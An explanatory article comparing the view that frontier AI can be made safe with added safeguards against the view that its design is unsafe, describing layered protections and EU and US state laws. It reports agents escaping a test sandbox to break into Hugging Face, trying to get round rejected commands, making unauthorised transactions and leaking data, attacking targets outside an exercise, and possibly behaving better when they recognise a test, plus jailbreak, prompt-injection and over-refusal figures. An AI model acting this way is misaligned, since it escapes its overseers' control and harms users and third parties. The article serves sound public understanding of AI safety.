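# Safeguards on today's AI models, or a different kind of AI: two positions on frontier risk and the policies they lead to

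## What the two positions are and what "architecture" means here

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today most of them are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and that developers then train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Many researchers think frontier models could do grave harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting outside anyone's control, but they disagree about the source of the danger.

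People who take the safeguards position think developers can keep the risks of current models acceptable by adding, testing and enforcing protections such as filters on a model's answers, monitoring, limits on access and outside audits. These safeguards leave the model's basic design unchanged. People who raise the architecture objection think the danger comes from how developers build these models, so added protections cannot be enough, and the remedy is a different kind of system or none at all. Part of the disagreement is about the word "architecture", which critics use for at least four different features of a model. These features are easier to tell apart once you know how a frontier model is built.

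### How developers build a frontier model

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most popular textbook on AI, described a deep neural network to a US Senate subcommittee as a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). A training program, not a person, sets these numbers. It gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next attempt comes closer. It makes quintillions of these adjustments over a training run. Most LLMs use a transformer, a network structure that can draw on all the earlier text in view when it computes what comes next.

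For an LLM, each training example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is whatever followed it. Simple language models date back to 1913. A model that only counts pairs of words learns that "birthday" often follows "happy" and that "under" seldom does, but the text it generates barely resembles English. A model that uses the three preceding words produces fairly grammatical but rambling text. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the senators used the preceding 3,000 words, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on several hundred billion words. To write, such a model picks a token (a word or a fragment of one), adds it to the text so far and repeats the process.

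At this point the model does little except continue text. Developers therefore train it on many thousands of conversations between paid participants, one playing the user and the other the machine. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a system receives numerical rewards and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of them. In Russell's account, thousands of people ranked candidate answers for qualities such as accuracy and politeness, the system derived a quality score from the rankings, and training pushed the model towards high scores. This made racist remarks and help with bioweapons rarer but did not eliminate them. Developers have since extended the method to tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

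In the last step, a developer gives the model tools, a list of commands such as opening a web page or running a program. Ordinary software carries out whatever command the model writes and returns the result as more text, and the model continues from there. A model that repeats this loop to reach a goal is an agent. Many companies now connect agents to their own records through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports figures from the security firm Netskope, which found that use of the protocol had grown fourfold in ten weeks and that 924 of every 10,000 security alerts concerned sensitive data coming out of AI systems, as opposed to workers pasting it in. Netskope has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but it is easy to see how agents add risk, since they can act on a bad answer and a chatbot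 can only give one.

### Four things that critics call the architecture

Strictly, "architecture" means the structure of the network. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest to objecting to that structure itself. Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) quotes him calling LLMs a "dead end" for anyone who wants human-level AI. His alternative is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which turns video into abstract representations and learns to predict those instead of words or raw pixels. He wants to use it to build world models, which are components that predict how a situation will change. Even here, "architecture" covers more than the network's structure, because JEPA also changes what the system learns to predict.

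That belongs to the training objective, which is mostly what Russell has had in mind. The word "architecture" appears in the title of an interview about his dissatisfaction with the whole approach to machine learning, *Stuart Russell on the flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), published two years before ChatGPT existed. He was criticising what he calls the standard model, in which designers build a system to optimise a fixed, known objective. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that this becomes untenable in real-world use because people find it so hard to specify an objective completely and correctly. He later added a complaint about LLMs in particular, that they learn by imitating human writers and may pick up human goals in the process. A new kind of network would not by itself solve either problem.

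Other critics use "architecture" to mean autonomy, which depends heavily on the tools and the loop. Adding these turns a chatbot into an agent without changing the model's parameters. A developer can therefore remove this hazard without retraining the model, but would also lose much of what customers pay for. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, objects to imitation and reward as sources of hidden goals, which matter far more in a system that can act on them.

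The remaining complaint is that today's models are general and opaque. One model writes poems, software and laboratory protocols. Its useful and dangerous abilities depend on the same parameters, and nobody can reliably remove the dangerous ones while keeping the rest. Russell told the Senate that these systems are black boxes even to people who can inspect every number inside them, because the numbers make so little sense. Earlier AI was built differently. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world Go champion in 2017, explores a tree of possible moves in the traditional way and uses neural networks only to choose branches and judge positions.

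Someone who calls the architecture unsafe may be making any of these four complaints, and a remedy for one can leave the others unresolved. A JEPA system is also a neural network that learns from data, so replacing an LLM with one would not obviously make the system easier to interpret. A company could strip every tool from an LLM and still have an opaque, general model with an objective that Russell distrusts.

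### Making AI safe, or making safe AI

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and is a prominent defender of the safeguards position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, which protections it adds and tests, and whether it holds the model back when something seems wrong. He thinks good choices can make the risks very small, though never zero, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be safe. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sums this up as a belief in "operational excellence" plus moderate caution, and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. But thezvi also grants that, economic and social effects aside, safeguards solve most of the problems of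 today's systems in practice, so the two disagree mainly about future systems.

Amodei's list includes training, which makes the two positions harder to separate. Reinforcement learning from human rankings is both part of how a developer builds a model and one of the model's first safeguards. The safeguards camp differs in that it keeps the general recipe (a large opaque network, text prediction, rewards, tools) and tries to do each step well.

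Russell (2024) objects to this approach. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he called the phrase "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap" because it treats AI systems as things that simply arrive. He compared the safety researcher's job to meeting an alien spaceship and having to make whatever is inside it harmless. He said the field should instead make safe AI, meaning systems that are safe because of how people build them, so a builder who did this properly would not need to test them. The contrast has become something of a slogan for him and is the title of a London Futurists podcast interview, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*.

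The spaceship comparison fits the parameters, which nobody wrote, better than the data, rewards and tools, which a developer chooses. The remark about testing also goes further than Russell's own proposals. In the same talk, he suggested that regulators might also require a detector for violations and an off switch as a backup. So he too would accept added protection, even for a design that should seldom need it.

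Chemical engineers had a similar argument about fifty years ago. On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a plant near Flixborough, in England, killed 28 of the 72 people on the site and seriously injured 36 others. The plant circulated large quantities of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure, and a hasty modification to the equipment may well have caused the disaster. One response to such an accident is to add better controls, such as stricter checks on modifications, more gas detectors and stronger relief valves. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, drew a different lesson in his 1978 paper "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". If a process can run on a tenth of the cyclohexane, there is less to burn even if the valves, alarms or managers fail. Engineers call this inherently safer design, using "safer" because no design removes every hazard. They contrast it with added protection,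 which controls a hazard that stays in the plant. The usual phrase in AI is "safe by design".

In this analogy, filters and monitors correspond to relief valves, and critics of the design are asking for the equivalent of less cyclohexane. The analogy is imperfect because AI researchers do not agree on which property of a frontier model corresponds to the cyclohexane, whereas Kletz knew what the hazardous material was and could weigh it. ASmaller inventory also still lets a plant deliver its product, but if the hazard in a model is its general ability, removing the hazard removes the product as well. Russell admitted in 2024 that his own alternatives were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

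### Two separate questions

People who agree on the engineering question of whether developers can make the present design safe can still disagree on the policy question of whether the state should restrict that design now.

Amodei answers yes to both. He regards a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but wants binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed compulsory third-party testing of the largest models and government power to block their release. A few months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked companies to slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up, without halting training.

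LeCun, who now heads the company AMI Labs, answers no to both. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that LLMs are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and he doubted that they could endanger humanity at all, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His separate argument about safety is that nobody can control a system that works by predicting text. In November 2026 he accused Amodei of hyping the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models, whose parameters anyone can download. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports the accusation and Amodei's statement that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban.

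Bengio doubts the design of today's AI models and wants governments to act. According to the Russian news report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), he was one of 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter in October 2026. The signatories asked for an international oversight body, isolation of models from outside networks during tests, independent supervision of those tests and a register of serious incidents. These are all safeguards for the kind of model that exists. A person can doubt that design and still want safeguards on it until somebody builds a better one. LeCun did not sign, and described the incidents behind the letter as engineering failures.

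Russell also wants the state to intervene. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reported that he told a conference in Paris in February 2026 that the behaviour of AI systems in tests should prompt policymakers to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, goes furthest and in recent years has campaigned for an international halt, though Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes its focus as mathematical approaches to safe AI.

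| | Can developers make the present design safe? | Should the state restrict it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, with careful training, testing and safeguards | Yes: compulsory tests, power to block releases, slower progress, no pause |
| LeCun | No: text prediction cannot be controlled | No: keep research and models open |
| Bengio | Doubtful: imitation and reward can produce hidden goals | Yes: international oversight and isolated testing |
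| Russell | No: nobody can prove that these models are safe | Yes: developers must prove that systems will not cross set red lines |
| MIRI | No: nobody knows how to control such systems once they surpass people | Yes: an international halt |

Russell said in 2024 that he agreed with LeCun on one thing, that LLMs may be a detour on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people in every relevant respect. They support opposite policies because they disagree about the danger in the meantime. LeCun worries that AI will come to mediate every digital interaction. He thinks a variety of open systems would protect against this, so restricting open models would make matters worse. Russell worries that opaque systems may already be forming goals of their own, and that the industry has an enormous incentive to make them stronger, since he puts the minimum cash value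 of AGI at about 15 quadrillion dollars.

The two questions are also distinct for people who want a pause. Texas Public Radio reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause until scientists establish clear safety rules. Someone could support that pause and still expect the present design to meet those rules once they exist.

Amodei and Russell disagree about AI design, but both use aviation as their example of how to regulate AI. Amodei has in mind technical tests and audits that a model must pass before release. Russell wants developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that a system will not cross certain lines, and he says the technology the companies have chosen makes this impossible. A regulator could approve some of today's frontier models under Amodei's standard, but none under Russell's if he is right about the technology.

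## How safeguards are added to an existing model

A developer that wants a model to pass the kind of test Amodei has in mind adds several protections at different points between a user's request and its effect on the world. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model is a good example because its system card, the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model, describes nearly all of these protections (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

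### Training the model to refuse

The innermost safeguard is trained into the model's own parameters. Developers collect example requests, some harmful, some harmless and many in between, and reward the model for refusing the harmful ones or for giving only the safe part of an answer. After this training, the model itself produces help, partial help or a refusal, with no separate program making the decision. The training makes safe responses more likely but does not guarantee them.

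Refusal training may make a model refuse someone with a good reason to ask, or a user may find a wording that gets a harmful request through, which researchers call a jailbreak. To make jailbreaks harder, OpenAI has an attacker model write them and trains the main model to refuse them. It then measured how often the model refused a fixed set of hostile prompts with every other safeguard switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 59% of the prompts about cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5%. For prompts about high-risk biology, the refusal rate rose from 5.8% to 97.3%.

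Those jumps exaggerate Astra's improvement over earlier GPT models, because the attackers had written the prompts specifically to beat those models. Astra's own scores are more credible, since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. On a less adversarial biology test, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while the share of benign requests that the model did not refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

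Agents also read text their users did not write, such as web pages and emails, and an attacker can plant instructions there. This is called prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra with safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted prompt injection in 99.79% of queries, but even at that rate an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries.

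### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. It reads the user's request and the main model's answer, so it can stop harmful content that refusal training let through. OpenAI runs classifiers in two stages. A fast one scans every conversation and checks only whether it concerns biological, chemical or cyber risk. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while working. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check blocks it or lets it continue.

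Classifiers miss requests that look innocent on their own. OpenAI expects some users to split a harmful project into steps that are each allowed and spread them over several conversations, accounts or tools, so it also reviews accounts over time and can restrict or ban them.

False alarms are a problem even for a very accurate filter, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful and a filter blocks 99% of them, or 9.9 on average. If it also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,990, that adds about 1,000 harmless requests. Only about one in a hundred blocked requests is then harmful, even though the filter classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly.

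This is a good reason to have two stages. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 99% of the real ones, about 10 harmless requests and 9.8 harmful ones would stay blocked. The second check can be slow and expensive because it examines only about 1,010 of the million requests.

The trade-off is harder with real classifiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. The test questions were all about biology, so the 4.7% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens. The answers to the 17.1% it didn't refuse were not all dangerous either, since SecureBio noted when it tested Sol that the answers a system gives vary widely in risk.

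OpenAI has accepted more false alarms for now. The company warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Monitoring what an agent does

Agents often do harm through their actions, so a filter on the final answer may come too late. OpenAI runs a monitor that uses the user's instructions, the model's written reasoning, its commands and their results to estimate whether the agent has gone beyond its instructions, for instance by deleting files or sending private data somewhere. If the problem looks severe, the monitor can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can sometimes review what happened and resume, but when another company's software is using the model, the task stops. Inside OpenAI, alerts also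 go to staff who can shut the work down.

OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can complete a harmful action before the monitor reacts, because the two run at the same time. It also acknowledges that some requests from other companies' software carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor cannot connect the steps of a task or pause it. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI found less revealing in Astra than in Sol.

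Codex has a stricter check, called Auto-review, in which a second model must approve any command that would run outside the agent's permitted area before it runs. In OpenAI's tests of what agents do after a rejection, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did.

### Restricting access to dangerous functions

Some dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, a security engineer often needs to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw before anyone will fix it. OpenAI therefore gives users more or less permissive versions of the same model, depending on their identity, organisation, purpose and past behaviour.

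In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a flaw, under standard limits and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue keeps some limits, since Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also applies stricter limits than usual to accounts that look risky.

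Vetting fails if a vetted user is malicious or if someone steals a vetted account. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to switch on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Vetting also excludes some honest people, such as researchers who work alone, who can't join the corresponding biology programme because it is only for organisations.

### Protecting the weights and isolating tests

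All the layers described so far work only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. A model's parameters, also called its weights, are stored in files. Anyone who copied those files could run the model without the classifiers, the monitor or the access checks, and could retrain it to stop refusing. Developers therefore encrypt the files and limit which people and programs can read or move them. They also scan outgoing traffic for signs of theft.

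A dishonest employee, a stolen password or a software flaw can defeat these controls. The damage is permanent because the company cannot recall a copy of the weights, whereas it can block a new jailbreak within days. The open models that LeCun favours lack this layer because their developers publish the weights.

Isolation protects the outside world while developers test a model. Testers often switch off some safeguards to find out the most the model can do. They run it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can execute commands but reach only permitted files, programs and networks. A wrong setting or a flaw in the sandbox can let the model out, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

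Sandboxes also become less secure as models improve. OpenAI tested its models on 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses for isolation. Sol solved one and Astra solved 10. OpenAI says its security does not depend on any of these programs alone, because it surrounds them with further barriers.

### What several layers are worth together

Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is 10 out of 10,000. If every layer misses the same attempts, 10% get through, or 1,000 out of 10,000. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases, even though the second system lets through a hundred times as many harmful attempts.

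Most real systems probably fall between these extremes. If the second layer misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses half of what is left, 2.5% gets through.

OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" their failures. That should help. A classifier that reads activations should also help, because it uses different evidence from one that reads text. But safeguards from the same company can have the same blind spots. If its experts overlook a route to a weapon, that route may be missing from both the refusal training and the classifier's list of threats. Finding out how much the failures overlap requires attacking the whole system at once.

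### What attacks on the whole system have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work for many different harmful requests. They record how much expert effort it takes to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took 40 times as much effort. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

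The 40-fold figure applies to certain kinds of request and to the models with the strongest safeguards. AISI found a way past every system it tested, and protection varied between models. AISI's team needed about six hours in May 2026 to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to break will stop a curious teenager but probably not a well-funded group. An expert could also share the jailbreak with people who could never have found it, so the safeguard keeps working only if the developer hears about the jailbreak and blocks it quickly. For this reason, AISI passes its findings to developers. Its joint biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

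OpenAI also attacked Astra itself. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and found new jailbreaks for developing exploits. The company then worked to block these jailbreaks. Four private firms, which could see which stage of the safeguards had stopped each attempt, found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Even so, OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and it aims to make them hard to find. Critics argue that such weaknesses cannot be patched.

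### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

Other tests measure harm that no user asked for. OpenAI tested its agents in realistic office software, including email, web browsers and sales tools. It made the tasks difficult by using vague instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted how often an agent did something harmful that its user had not wanted. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions about when the agent must stop and ask for approval.

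| Misaligned outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Users get the confirmation policy by default, so the improvement that matters to them is from 8.0% to 3.0%, not the larger fall from 18.8% to 3.4%. The result for Sol may be more interesting, because written instructions alone cut its rate by more than half, and OpenAI could add them without retraining the model.

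Sol was also fairly easy to improve on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that the GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed the user's intent in coding tasks, so part of Astra's progress may be a recovery from an unusually bad predecessor.

A more serious worry is that Astra may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence in either direction. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra could be faking good behaviour and still pass many of OpenAI's tests.

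OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and let two models, Sol and Astra, each take the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The gap remained when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Awareness of testing is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, though a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

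AISI tested Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises in which the internet appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks, but someone had to anticipate the need for them.

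### How companies decide which safeguards a model needs

An unreliable filter that may do no harm on a weak model could be disastrous on a strong one, so companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage even before release.

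In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

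In one of the company's later tests, experts supervised Astra but gave it no hints while it attacked a widely used web browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that the experts found lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests, so OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. Instead, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical on 1 September.

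The rating and the Hugging Face break-in were setbacks for OpenAI. After the break-in, it paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August while it improved isolation and monitoring. It released Astra on 3 September but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Refusal training can make these ratings too low, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers when it tests for knowledge of biological weapons. On 60 questions about practical laboratory skills, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert benchmark of 80%. OpenAI rates Astra High in biology, but not Critical.

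An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. Outside testers supply evidence but have no veto under the framework, so OpenAI both earns money from a release and judges whether it is safe.

Such a commitment can weaken, as Anthropic's did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise.

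The new version still has thresholds for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, models that could help expert teams make far worse ones, models with an opportunity for catastrophic sabotage, and models that could automate research. Anthropic's working test for automated research is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

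For each threshold, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ little for known weapons, where Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first ones, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, along with exemptions for trusted users, searches for jailbreaks and protection of the model weights. They differ much more for automated research. Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to make a strong case that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises security research, complete logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and public reports with outside review, but it does not guarantee that these will be enough.

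Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, for as long as that lead lasts. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet show the same.

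This argument makes sense for a single company, but accepting it removes the firm pledge in a close race, when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. A voluntary framework can change this quickly because only the company has to agree, which is why many supporters of safeguards want them in law.

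### The case for adding safeguards

The best argument for safeguards is that they work on models people already use. A safer design that arrives in ten years won't reduce the risk from an agent handling someone's email today. Developers can also add some safeguards quickly, as Sol's confirmation policy shows.

Outsiders can also measure the results. AISI can attack a system, record how long it takes, report the weakness and try again after the developer has fixed it. SecureBio can count the harmful requests that got through and the harmless ones that were blocked. Some of their results embarrassed the developers, which is a good reason to take the favourable ones seriously. Nobody can yet run the same tests on an alternative design that matches a frontier model's abilities, because nobody has built one.

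Safeguards may not need to be perfect. OpenAI expects that a novice who wanted to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so one successful jailbreak would not be enough. Every further attempt would give the company another chance to notice and ban the account. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. One disaster OpenAI plans for is a self-spreading attack on widely used software, for which an attacker might need only one successful jailbreak.

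## How the safeguards position becomes law

Laws on frontier AI make parts of company policies such as Anthropic's compulsory, and most of these laws are similar. They cover a handful of companies, usually identified by both their revenue and the computing power they use in training. Each company must assess how its models could cause a catastrophe, publish a framework with its thresholds and safeguards, apply those safeguards, and report serious incidents to a regulator. Some laws and many proposals also require outside audits, and a few let a government stop a release.

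Regulators gain information from the early steps and control from the last ones. US states have mostly passed laws that provide information, the European Union has laws that provide both, and US federal policymakers are still debating how much of either to adopt.

### What the EU and the states require

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it. Developers of the most powerful models must also attack their own models in tests, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if the risk is serious enough, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

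| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code of Practice) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
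| Can the regulator withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

The AI Act leaves open what a good risk assessment contains. A voluntary Code of Practice fills much of the gap and names four risks that signatories must assess: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four. It also has a procedure for "critical safety incidents", which is California's term, so OpenAI seems to be using one document to answer two regulators.

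METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has written a sample framework based on the Code and SB 53 that any developer may copy. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the rules, and that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A regulator can easily check that a company has published every section, but it is much harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

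The AI Act defines the incidents that must be reported as those involving deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems may cause none of these. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* favours reading the rules according to their purpose and points to the Code, which also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. EU guidelines apply that term to breaches of the model or its physical infrastructure. It is less clear whether the term also covers a model's attack on someone else's systems.

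California's definition has a similar gap. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Amodei notes, so OpenAI might have had a fair argument that it did not have to report the break-in to California.

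SB 53 mainly adds a requirement that a large developer follow the framework it publishes. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and did not prevent this. Anthropic had in any case written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California. thezvi takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". How much SB 53 achieves depends partly on the state's regulators, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the regulators' choices will matter well beyond California.

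New York's law resembles California's but sets a shorter deadline and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. Anthropic backed all three as transparency measures, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but by June 2026 Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. His evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide.

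### From a voluntary accord to a federal bill

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation, but it is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Even so, the signatories may find it awkward to oppose a law that requires the same audits.

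Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had written to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

Proposals for a statute had been accumulating since June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a single week in which the White House issued an executive order, OpenAI published a blueprint, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft. Anthropic published its own framework the same month. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have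 to issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

By October, Anthropic's staff were showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

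The draft would also take away other federal agencies' power to suspend a model. Only months before the draft, in June, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. The draft would override some state laws too, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

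Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They think the states may still move faster than Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for a compulsory risk framework, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself.

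### Amodei's case for slowing down

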